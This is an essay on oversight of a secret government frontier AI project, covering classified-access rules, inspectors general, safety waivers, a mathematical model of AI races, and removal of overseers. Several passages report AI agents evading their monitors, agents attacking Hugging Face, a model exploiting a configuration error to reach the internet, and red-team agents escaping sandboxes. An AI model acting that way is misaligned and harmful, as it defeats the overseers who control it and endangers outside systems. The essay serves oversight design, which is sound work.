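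The board still needs risk estimates, because the risks of small steps add up. If a project takes 12 steps in a year and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 11 percent. A board that judged each step separately might approve all 12. Hastings-Woodhouse's risk monitoring team could instead keep a running total of the risk, and the board could refuse a step that looked acceptable alone because the project had already used up its risk allowance for the year. The early estimates would be little better than informed guesses. The team could improve them by also predicting things it could soon check, such as whether a model would try to exceed its permissions in the next month, and tracking how often it was right.

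## Access to classified work

An overseer can't refuse approval for a training run it doesn't know about, or judge a safety case whose evidence it can't read. In a secret project, its access depends on the rules for classified information. Presidents have written most of these rules, and the main ones are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order is still in force, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

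### How a request can fail

Suppose Congress gives an inspector the right to see all information about the project. She hears that an AI agent got around its monitor, and she asks for the logs.

Someone must first decide how secret the logs are. Officials can classify scientific and technological information related to national security. They mark it Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". The president, the vice president, an agency head or an official they authorize makes this decision, so for the logs it would probably fall to someone in the department running the project.

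The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. A cleared person who suspects this can challenge the decision and appeal to a panel of officials from several departments. But the agency head can appeal the panel's ruling to the president, and the information stays classified in the meantime.

The inspector also needs a security clearance. An agency head or a deputy must find her eligible, and she must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Agencies are supposed to establish that a person needs access before they start the clearance process, so a department that disputed her need could stop her before anyone had looked at her background.

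Even with a clearance, a safety reviewer can see only the classified information she has a need to know. Executive Order 13526 defines this need as "a determination within the executive branch" that her official work requires the specific information. A manager might agree that she needs a summary of an incident but not the logs.

The project might also be a special access program, which has its own list of approved people. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only the director of national intelligence, the Attorney General, the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and their principal deputies can create one. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules aren't enough. Both would be easy to argue for the weights of a frontier model. The Energy or Defense Secretary, who could create such a program, might also be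 running the project. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, already heads the Super Intelligence Force.

The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, checks that agencies follow the classification rules. But an agency head can bar everyone in the office from a special access program except the director and one employee, or the director alone. The three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents had too much material to read themselves, and one official working alone would have had the same problem.

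The inspector would also depend on others for access to the room, the network and the documents. She can't take classified material off the premises without permission, and the department's head sets the rules for the department's computers. The inspector would probably have to read the logs in the project's building, on an account set up by the project's managers. If another agency supplied some of the information, it may have reserved the right to approve each new reader.

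Any official in this chain can stop the inspector without openly defying Congress, because one refusal is enough and the official can claim to be protecting secrets.

The government has begun to classify how it measures AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to share certain new models with the government before other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The American Bazaar reported that the order also set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". An overseer without the right clearances might not know which threshold a model had crossed.

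### What the *Egan* case decided

Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a submarine repair base in Washington State. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions he hadn't disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so the Navy dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees.

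In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not judge whether the Navy was right to deny Thomas Egan a security clearance. The board could check only whether his job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and followed the required steps, and whether he could have moved to a less sensitive job. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that outsiders without the relevant expertise could not reasonably review a clearance decision, because it is a prediction about a person's future behavior.

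An agency can deny a clearance to someone who has done nothing wrong, for example because close relatives live in a hostile country. The usual test is whether access is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The U.S. Supreme Court has said this test means that clearance decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials".

Suppose an inspector reports the project's managers for disabling a monitor, and a week later their department withdraws her clearance. The U.S. Code calls for standards under which agencies normally give reasons and let the person respond before a final decision, but an agency head can still end access if national security requires it. Egan had the right to appeal within the Navy, yet the Navy removed him before its appeals board ruled. Under *Egan*, the Merit Systems Protection Board could confirm that the inspector's job required a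 clearance and that she no longer had one, but it could not find that the managers had invented the reason for withdrawing it. The department could therefore remove her by withdrawing her clearance, even though it had no power to dismiss her.

*Egan* leaves Congress some room to legislate. The case was about a civil service law, and Blackmun wrote that courts hesitate to interfere in national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) points out that officials and scholars often cite the decision as proof of broad and even unchecked presidential power, although the case began as a question about what Congress had intended.

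However, Blackmun also wrote that the president's authority over secrets comes primarily from the Constitution and doesn't depend on a grant from Congress. A president could use that passage to challenge a law that forced him to clear a particular inspector. Congress would have a stronger legal position if it left the clearance decision alone and regulated the project instead. If an inspector lost access, the law could bar the project from passing its next checkpoint until she regained access or the overseer had a cleared replacement.

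### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits and investigates a federal department from within. The law gives inspectors general a right to nearly all of their department's records, but Congress has let several department heads override that right on national-security grounds.

The Defense Secretary has one of the broadest vetoes. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General*, the Secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from starting or finishing an inquiry, seeing certain information or issuing a subpoena. The veto covers operational plans, intelligence and any other matter whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security, which could include almost everything in a frontier AI project. The inspector general must report the veto to Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary then has 30 days to explain it.

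The Energy Secretary's power is narrower. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy* lets the Secretary deny the department's inspector general access to intelligence, information on safeguarding nuclear materials, and "Restricted Data", a legal category that covers nuclear weapon designs. The logs of an ordinary AI training run might not fit any of these categories, though a model trained on weapons data probably would. A Secretary who uses this power must give the inspector general written reasons within seven days, and the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days of receiving them.

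The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar veto. No Secretary had ever used it, according to Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office (2026), but the department found other ways to block its inspector general, Joseph Cuffari. In a March 2, 2026, letter to Congress, he wrote that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work, and listed 11 denials. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the department, attached Cuffari's letter to one of his own.

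Cuffari's office was reviewing how the Secret Service handled intelligence about threats, after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. An intelligence agency outside the Department of Homeland Security ran a restricted program with relevant information and approved Cuffari's access. The department's intelligence office then had to give him the security briefing that formally admits a person to such a program. Cuffari considered this a formality, but he wrote that the office had refused to give the briefing since September 2025. It also refused to brief his investigators for a criminal case involving national security.

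In that criminal case, the department offered access to a counterintelligence database, but only on conditions that would have revealed the investigation to people who might be involved in it. Cuffari's office had asked for access in April 2025 and was still waiting 11 months later. Elsewhere in the department, officials gave his auditors database extracts instead of direct access, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the extracts were complete.

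James Percival, the department's general counsel, suggested that Cuffari was going on "fishing expeditions" and wanted constant access to every system, which Cuffari denied. Percival also asked for a list of all open investigations. According to The Hill, he said the Secretary needed it to evaluate whether she might ever want to use her veto, and that neither he nor she had tried to halt an inquiry.

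Cuffari's letter gives only his side, but his account shows a weakness in the law. If the Secretary had used the veto, she would have had to sign a written explanation, and Cuffari would have had to report it to Congress. Her subordinates got much the same result by refusing informally, which triggered neither duty. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also had trouble with unanswered requests.

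### Congress and its auditors

The House and Senate intelligence committees are entitled to be told about intelligence activities, generally in writing. But the law requires this only to the extent consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

For the most sensitive covert actions, the president can limit advance notice to eight members of Congress: the top two members of each intelligence committee and the party leaders in each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this "Gang of Eight" rule to a 1980 law. An older practice, the "Gang of Four", limits some briefings to the top two members of each committee. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that officials give restricted briefings without a written record or note-taking,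 and that observers described early ones as oral and often cursory.

Eight legislators might hear that a model had passed its tests without being able to ask an expert whether the model had recognized that it was being tested. They could object or try to cut the project's funding, but they would have to persuade colleagues who weren't allowed to know the reason. These notification laws apply to intelligence activities, and a project run by the Energy Department might not count as one. Congress would need to name the committees entitled to full reports.

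The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has technical staff and long experience auditing secret programs, but intelligence agencies have often resisted it. Aftergood (2011) reported that the executive branch wanted to confine oversight of intelligence to the intelligence committees. Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, said this resistance had "greatly impeded" GAO's work even for those committees, according to McClanahan (2023).

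In 2010 Congress left it to the director of national intelligence, who heads the intelligence agencies, to write the rules for GAO's access to them. A congressional official called the first draft "shockingly bad". The final version, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), was better. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that Dodaro welcomed its presumption of cooperation and its requirement that agencies respond on time and report delays. The Federation's *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence* describes a Pentagon directive that instructed officials not to refuse GAO automatically, but conceded that GAO might be unable to force them to hand over intelligence.

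| Overseer | What it may see | Who can refuse | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general | Nearly all department records | The Defense Secretary, on national-security grounds | Report to Congress within 30 days; Secretary's reasons within 30 more |
| Energy Department inspector general | Nearly all department records | The Energy Secretary, for nuclear secrets and intelligence | Written reasons within 7 days; report to Congress within 30 more |
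| Intelligence committees | Notice of intelligence activities | The president, who can limit notice of covert actions to eight members | Members can object or try to cut funding |
| GAO | Agency records, with special rules for intelligence | The intelligence agencies | Officials try to settle the dispute at the lowest possible level |

None of these refusals automatically stops the secret work.

### Writing access into law

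An AI project should face a consequence when it refuses to give its overseer a document. The law could treat the document as missing evidence and bar the overseer from approving the step it concerned. Managers in a hurry would then have a reason to respond quickly. This would work for checkpoints but not for an incident already under way, when the overseer needs the records before any dispute about access is settled.

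Congress should also give the overseer access directly, rather than a right to ask for it. The statute could list what the overseer may see, including training logs, test results, permissions, incident reports and draft safety rules. It could declare that the overseer's cleared staff have a need to know all of this for their official work, so that they would not need a project manager's approval each time.

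A third agency should grant and withdraw clearances. The project's department could submit evidence against an inspector but not decide the case. Finding a neutral agency would be hard, because intelligence, defense and federal personnel officials already lead the Super Intelligence Force. A panel of career officials from two departments with no part in the project might be the best available choice, although they would still answer to the president. Once the panel had cleared someone, the overseer's own security officer should give the final briefing, so that the project couldn't stall it as Homeland Security did.

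Under the White House order, an agency head who wants to keep the secrecy watchdog away from especially sensitive information has 60 days to send the president a written case. The watchdog has no access until the president replies, and the order sets no deadline for that reply. By contrast, the rule already suggested for an AI law would treat silence as consent to access after two working days.

Only the head of the department should be able to refuse the overseer's request for access, and the refusal should be a signed letter sent to the overseer and to cleared members of Congress on the same day. The duty to report should cover every request that the project fails to meet, including those it answers with a vague promise.

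Some requests for records would alert the people under investigation. If an inspector suspects that an engineer has been deleting records, asking the engineer's manager for them could ruin the inquiry. Cuffari's investigators once had standing access to a database about cleared employees, which let them look people up without alerting anyone, but the department revoked that access in September 2025. The AI overseer's read-only accounts should therefore cover permission records as well as logs, and no project manager should be able to see the overseer's searches.

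The overseer would also need a locked workspace at each site, with computers that its own staff control. These should be powerful enough to rerun tests and run AI models that read the logs. The overseer should choose those models itself and keep the project's staff from altering them, so that it wouldn't have to rely on a model it was investigating, as the outsiders at OpenAI did.

The law should also let the overseer warn people in danger. If an AI agent in a secret project attacked a hospital's computers, the hospital would need to know even though nobody there had a clearance. Agency heads can already share classified information with uncleared people when there is an imminent threat to life. But the head of the project's department might hesitate to reveal an accident the department was responsible for, so the overseer should have the same power.

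### What the public could read

The overseer could publish a report with a classified annex, as the Drell panel did in 1990. Under the order on classified information, officials are already supposed to put secrets in an addendum, whenever practicable, if the secrets make up only a small part of a document. The overseer should write the public version itself. The project's department could then ask it to remove particular sentences, but would have to give a reason for each and meet a deadline.

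Much of what the public would want to know about the overseer itself would be of little use to a rival:

- How many requests for access the project refused or left unanswered, and how old the oldest one is.
- How many safety waivers the technical authority granted, and how often staff objected.
- What share of shutdown drills succeeded.
- How many serious incidents occurred, and whether they harmed anyone outside.
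- Whether the overseer has vacancies, and whether any of its inspectors have lost their clearances.

The project would have good reason to keep its model weights, training methods, chip counts, detailed test scores and unfixed security flaws secret. Some facts that seem harmless alone could also reveal sensitive information when combined. For example, the number of checkpoints passed each month might show how fast the project was moving. The order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts for this reason. The overseer could avoid most such problems by publishing yearly totals a few months after the year ends.

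Neighbors of a secret site would want to know more about it. Tri-Valley CAREs (2026), a group that monitors Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, complained that the laboratory had announced it would lead 10 Genesis Mission projects and join 19 others but had not disclosed their funding or which facilities they would use. The group also worries that AI work on nuclear weapons will depend on classified data and internal model outputs that nobody can examine in normal public reviews. A government could probably disclose a large data center's location and its water and electricity use, since the building would be hard to hide anyway. Exact power use over time might reveal when training runs began, so a yearly figure would be safer.

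### The security cost of oversight

The main objection to this access is that each additional person could steal secrets or become a target for foreign spies. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on the project and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking something serious in a given year. If these chances are independent, the project has about a 39 percent chance of at least one serious leak that year. Adding 30 overseers with the same individual risk raises it to about 40 percent.

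That calculation understates the risk that overseers add. An inspector might know the whole project, while an engineer might know only one part, so the inspector would be a much better target. If each overseer added as much risk as ten engineers, the chance of a leak would rise to about 48 percent. Managers would be right to object to that, and the oversight body should divide its own secrets too. Most inspectors could work at one site or on one subject, with only a few people seeing everything.

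On-site inspection greatly reduces the risk of model weights being stolen. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill more than 300 million printed pages at 3,000 bytes a page, so an inspector who tests it on a computer inside the building, with no way to connect a drive or send out large files, can't leave with a copy. Sending the weights to the overseer's headquarters would create a second site from which they could be stolen.

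It helps much less against the theft of ideas, because an inspector could memorize a new training method that fits on one page. But inspectors don't need to know every method to check permissions or look for disabled monitors. METR's team at Anthropic works without access to the architecture of the company's models. Only the few specialists who audit training methods would need to know them in detail.

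The overseer's data connection would also be a risk. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the data centers used for training be air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. A live feed of logs to an office in Washington would break that isolation. The logs could instead go through a one-way link to the overseer's locked room at the site, where inspectors would work in shifts. To alert people elsewhere at night, the overseer could use a separate alarm that transmitted only a signal to come in.

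Inspectors would face the same background checks as the project's staff, and Congress could give them the same penalties for leaking, as it already has for GAO staff who see intelligence, according to the U.S. Code. Neither measure would stop a determined spy, but the project would rely on both for its own engineers too.

Inspectors could also prevent some thefts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a weak boundary, and a foreign spy might get in through the same kind of weakness. A manager trying to finish a training run might leave the weakness unfixed for another week, but an inspector would have no reason to delay the fix.

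## Safety decisions under race pressure

Unlike an inspector, the officials who receive her findings have deadlines to meet. A president who wanted a faster project could leave its overseer in place, because competition can gradually weaken the overseer without changing its legal powers.

Suppose the overseer normally takes six weeks to review a new model. Intelligence officials report that a rival has nearly finished a similar one, and the project's director asks for an answer in three weeks, just this once. The overseer agrees, finds nothing alarming in the parts it has time to examine, and approves the model. When the next model arrives, the director treats three weeks as normal and asks for two.

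Waivers can become routine in a similar way. Waiving the test of a new monitor once may be sensible if staff can watch the agents another way. If nothing goes wrong, managers will cite that when they ask for the next waiver, although one month without incident is weak evidence about a rare failure. By the time of the *Columbia* accident, NASA had waivers for most of the shuttle's worst hazards.

Officials can also recast a safety finding as a strategic question. For example, the overseer might report that AI agents evade their monitor in one test out of ten, and an aide might summarize this for the president as a choice about whether to let the rival take the lead. National-security advisers who have never seen the tests would then dominate the discussion.

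On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda that set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that his department now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast it deploys AI and told it to report on them at least monthly. His orders concern the military's use of AI, but the same department might one day run a frontier project. Managers who must report speed every month, but no measure of safety, will conclude that speed matters more.

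### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how a race could lead reasonable people to take extreme risks. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum called μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

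A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They found that the danger always grows with enmity and usually grows with the number of teams. It shrinks as capability becomes more important than risk-taking. If capability hardly matters, no team takes any precautions.

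Their most surprising result was that knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. The table uses their equations to show the chance of disaster in a race with μ = 2, where the largest possible advantage in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Race | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
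| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but a close rival forces it to cut its precautions. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a leader that is at least 1 ahead takes every precaution. A team that knows none of the capabilities has less to gain from cutting safety, because it can't tell whether the cut would change the result. However, for less hostile teams in a race where capability matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

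These percentages are not forecasts, because real teams choose their precautions many times and some safety work improves their product. The model also has no regulator. An overseer with stop authority would set a minimum safety level for one team, and that team's leaders would resent it if their rival had no such minimum.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to have a geopolitics division that tracks adversaries' progress and plans for crises, such as a threat of military action or the theft of model weights. The president would need this information for diplomacy. But the race model is a reason to keep it from the staff who judge whether a system is safe. Whether a monitor works doesn't depend on whether a rival is two weeks behind. The intelligence may also be wrong, and a project that wrongly believed a rival was close could give up its precautions unnecessarily.

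### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple rule can separate the safety question from the strategic one. Suppose the overseer wants to halt work for a month to review a new model. Let p₀ be the chance of a catastrophe without the review, p₁ the chance with it, and C the cost of the catastrophe. Let q be the amount by which the halt raises the chance that a rival wins, and R the cost of the rival winning. The halt is worth its cost if:

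(p₀ − p₁) × C > q × R

Suppose, for illustration, that halting for a safety review would lower the chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to 3 percent but raise the rival's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. Because the halt would lower the chance of catastrophe by twice as much as it would raise the chance of losing the race, the project should halt if a catastrophe would be more than half as bad as losing.

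The rule can also show when a shorter review is reasonable. Suppose the first two weeks of review lower the risk from 5 percent to 3.5 percent and the next two lower it to 3 percent, while each two-week period adds half a percentage point to the rival's chances. The first two weeks are worthwhile if C is more than a third of R, but the next two are worthwhile only if C is more than R. A director who asks for a two-week review may therefore have a good case, but the overseer should say how much risk the other two weeks would have removed.

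The overseer should estimate p₀ and p₁, because its staff can examine the model, the safeguards and the results of earlier reviews. The staff have no special knowledge of a rival's laboratories or of what the rival would do with a powerful AI. Intelligence agencies can help estimate q, but an elected official should answer for both q and R. How much the country should risk to avoid losing a race is a political judgment, and voters may disagree with their leaders about it. In a September poll reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast".

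If one office made all the estimates, it could adjust any of them to get the answer it wanted. An overseer worried about China might report a lower p₀ without saying why, and readers could not tell whether the model had become safer or the rival more threatening. If separate offices make the estimates, a president who rejects a halt has to do so on strategic grounds.

The estimates will be rough, so the overseer should give ranges. If it thinks the review would reduce the risk by 0.5 to 4 percentage points, the halt is worthwhile at the low end only if C is more than twice R, and at the high end if C is more than a quarter of R. The official should also keep a running total of the delays, because small gains for the rival add up just as the risks of small steps do.

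### The case that losing is worse

Many officials think R is very large. Hegseth wrote in his January memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, has also said that the risk of not being first is high. According to AP, President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, which he considers critical to global competition.

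There is a serious argument against halting an American project during a race. A hostile government with the best AI might be able to disable other countries' weapons or dictate terms to them. It might also be more careless, in which case an American halt would only change which country caused an accident. Even a two-week halt could matter if the rival were two weeks behind.

With the illustrative numbers above, however, skipping the review makes sense only if the rival's victory (R) would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe (C). R includes the chance that the rival's own AI causes the same catastrophe, but even if that were certain, it would make R only about equal to C. The rest of R would have to come from harm the rival did with a working AI.

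That is plausible if the catastrophe is a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars and the alternative is foreign domination. It is much harder to believe if the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, since the winner's own citizens would suffer too. The argument for racing is strongest when the rival is very close and the review would find little. If the halt raised the rival's chances by 5 points instead of 1, the catastrophe would have to be two and a half times as bad as losing to justify the halt.

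Hegseth's sentence
 settles the comparison for every system in advance. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the memo for treating procedural safeguards as liabilities. An overseer under such a policy could still report its findings, but officials would already have decided what to do about them.

### How AI companies handled the pressure in 2026

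Anthropic accepted part of the competitive argument in February 2026, when it dropped an implied pledge from its safety policy to stop developing or deploying a model if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

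Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such a model is roughly one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic will delay only while it believes it has "a significant lead". In terms of the halt rule, it has promised to stop when q is small. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is, and it admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure.

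Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's old pledge to pause had an escape clause for cases where competitors failed to take similar precautions, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think it is better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also note that under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. A government project with automatic halts would put the same pressure on whoever judged whether a model had reached a threshold, which is a good reason to give that job to the overseer.

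OpenAI paused some of its research after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covered.

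OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided for itself that it had met them. The government had no formal part in a related decision to delay the release of the Astra model. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

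In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents found ways to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on October 1. It announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found in its monitoring system.

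These pauses count against the most pessimistic reading of the race model, since a company with strong competitors gave up weeks of training. But OpenAI began them after its own systems had shown that something was wrong, and it alone decided when to resume. Pressure on an overseer would be strongest when deciding whether to resume, because managers have by then fixed the problems they know about and each further day of waiting seems wasted. Congress could require the project to get the overseer's approval before restarting after any safety halt, including one the project ordered itself.

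### The stockpile clause

The law governing the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board already addresses conflicts between safety and a strategic goal. Under a clause reprinted in govinfo's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*, the Energy Secretary may determine that carrying out a safety recommendation would affect the department's ability to meet the year's requirements for the nuclear stockpile. The Secretary must then send the president and six congressional committees a report containing the recommendation and the determination. This is an exception to the usual duty to complete the work within a year.

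One very good feature of the clause is that the safety recommendation must accompany the strategic objection, so the president and Congress can read what the experts advised. The Secretary doesn't have to dispute the Board's technical findings to explain why the work won't go ahead.

The rest of the clause is weak. The Secretary alone decides whether there is a conflict, and almost any effect on the stockpile would qualify. The Secretary doesn't have to estimate how many weapons the safety work would delay, or how much danger workers would face without it. The clause sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the president to decide anything. The law's faster procedure for severe threats does require the president to decide and to promptly give the committees the reasons.

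An AI law could combine the two procedures. If the head of the project's department believed that a halt would help a rival, he would send the president the overseer's unedited finding, with a separate estimate of q and an explanation of R. The overseer could attach a reply on any technical point. The president would have five days to decide. The work would stay stopped until then, and the halt would stand if the president did nothing. Cleared members of Congress would get all the documents along with the decision.

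### Rules for waivers

The law should distinguish between two kinds of waiver. The technical authority should sign a waiver granted for technical reasons, such as letting engineers skip a test because another safeguard does the same job. If the president overrides the overseer because of the schedule or a rival, the president should sign the waiver, since that means accepting a danger for political reasons.

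One named person should sign each waiver, because if a committee approves it, every member can later say that the others seemed confident. The signatory should state in writing which requirement the project won't meet, how much risk the overseer thinks this adds, and why the work can't wait. Saying that the work is urgent for national security should not be enough, since that would be true of everything the project did.

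Waivers also need an expiry date, so that they don't go unreviewed for years as many of NASA's did. An AI waiver might last 30 days, and a renewal would need new reasons and count as a new waiver. If the project needed a third waiver for the same requirement, the technical authority should have to either change the requirement openly or enforce it. Some requirements are badly written, and repeated waivers are a sign of that.

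Cleared members of Congress should receive each waiver the day it is signed. The nuclear law requires the Board and the Energy Secretary each to report denials of access. Congress could similarly require an AI overseer and the project to submit separate lists of waivers, and compare them to find any waiver missing from one list.

The public could see only the yearly count. If the project waived a requirement for 3 of 40 major steps one year and 19 of 40 the next, outsiders would know that exceptions were becoming normal, but not what the steps were. A president determined to race could still sign all 19 waivers. Congress could forbid waivers for a few requirements, such as being able to shut a model down. For the rest, these rules would mainly make it harder to hide or forget who accepted the risk.

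### Agreement with a rival

A project could run longer reviews with less risk of losing the race if its rival had agreed to pause too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. An agreement affects the halt rule mainly by reducing q. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the rival secretly keeps working, and that a halt gives the rival no advantage if it stops too. The halt then raises the rival's chance of winning by 0.2 points instead of 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the halt is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than a tenth as bad as losing, whereas without the agreement it would have to be more than half as bad.

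That calculation depends on being able to detect cheating. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project set up a separate team to develop ways to verify an agreement, including controls built into AI chips, and that it work with other countries on common standards. She also wants the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up the race if they find they can't build AGI safely. That would be much easier if the verification tools already existed, so the team should start work when the project does.

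Verification need not conflict with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because inspectors could confirm that a data center had not started a large training run and still not learn how capable the rival's models were. An agreement should reveal as much as possible about compliance and as little as possible about who is ahead. However, Armstrong and his colleagues note that secrecy about capability can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

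An agreement between companies or countries can also start with conditional promises. Anthropic says it will match its competitors' level of protection, and delay its own models until it does, if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risks. Two governments could make similar promises, but each would need evidence about the other's safeguards, which a government running a secret project would be reluctant to share. A trusted overseer on each side could certify that its own country's project had stopped, though the rival government would want to check this.

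Even a reliable agreement would not remove ordinary schedule pressure. The shipyard working on *Thresher* limited its tests of the pipe joints to avoid delaying a single submarine.

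## Appointment, removal, budget and quorum

A president can stop an overseer from objecting without overruling each objection or changing the legal powers Congress gave it. He can appoint allies who won't use those powers, dismiss members who object, cut or withhold funding, or leave seats empty until the overseer lacks the quorum it needs to act.

A president who can appoint board members but not dismiss them gains a majority slowly. Suppose an AI safety board has five members with staggered five-year terms, so that one seat opens each year. A new president who inherited five critics would wait two to three years, until three terms had ended, before his appointees held a majority. If he could dismiss members, he could remove three critics on his first day. If the board needed a quorum of three members to make decisions, the remaining two could decide nothing until he chose to nominate replacements.

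Seats can stay empty for years. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is short of members because the White House has not nominated enough people, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

Dismissing one key official may be enough to change an agency's position on a case. In 2024 the National Labor Relations Board accused SpaceX of firing eight engineers over an open letter that criticized Elon Musk. The board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, rejected the company's argument that the case belonged to a different agency. Trump dismissed her in January 2025, SpaceX raised the argument again, and the board dropped the case on that ground, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight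 of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026). Her dismissal may not have caused the reversal, because the other agency had by then issued an opinion in SpaceX's favor, but the labor board requested that opinion only after she had left.

### How the law on dismissals changed

The Constitution sets out how a president appoints senior officials but not how he may dismiss them. In 1926, in a case about a postmaster in Oregon, the Supreme Court ruled that a president may dismiss officials who carry out the laws for him, and that Congress can't require him to get the Senate's consent first.

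The Court made an exception in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died, and his executor sued for back pay. The justices unanimously ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later gave similar protection to members of many other agencies, including the NRC.

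In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend the exception to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has a single director. According to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts described the exception as covering only multimember agencies without substantial executive power.

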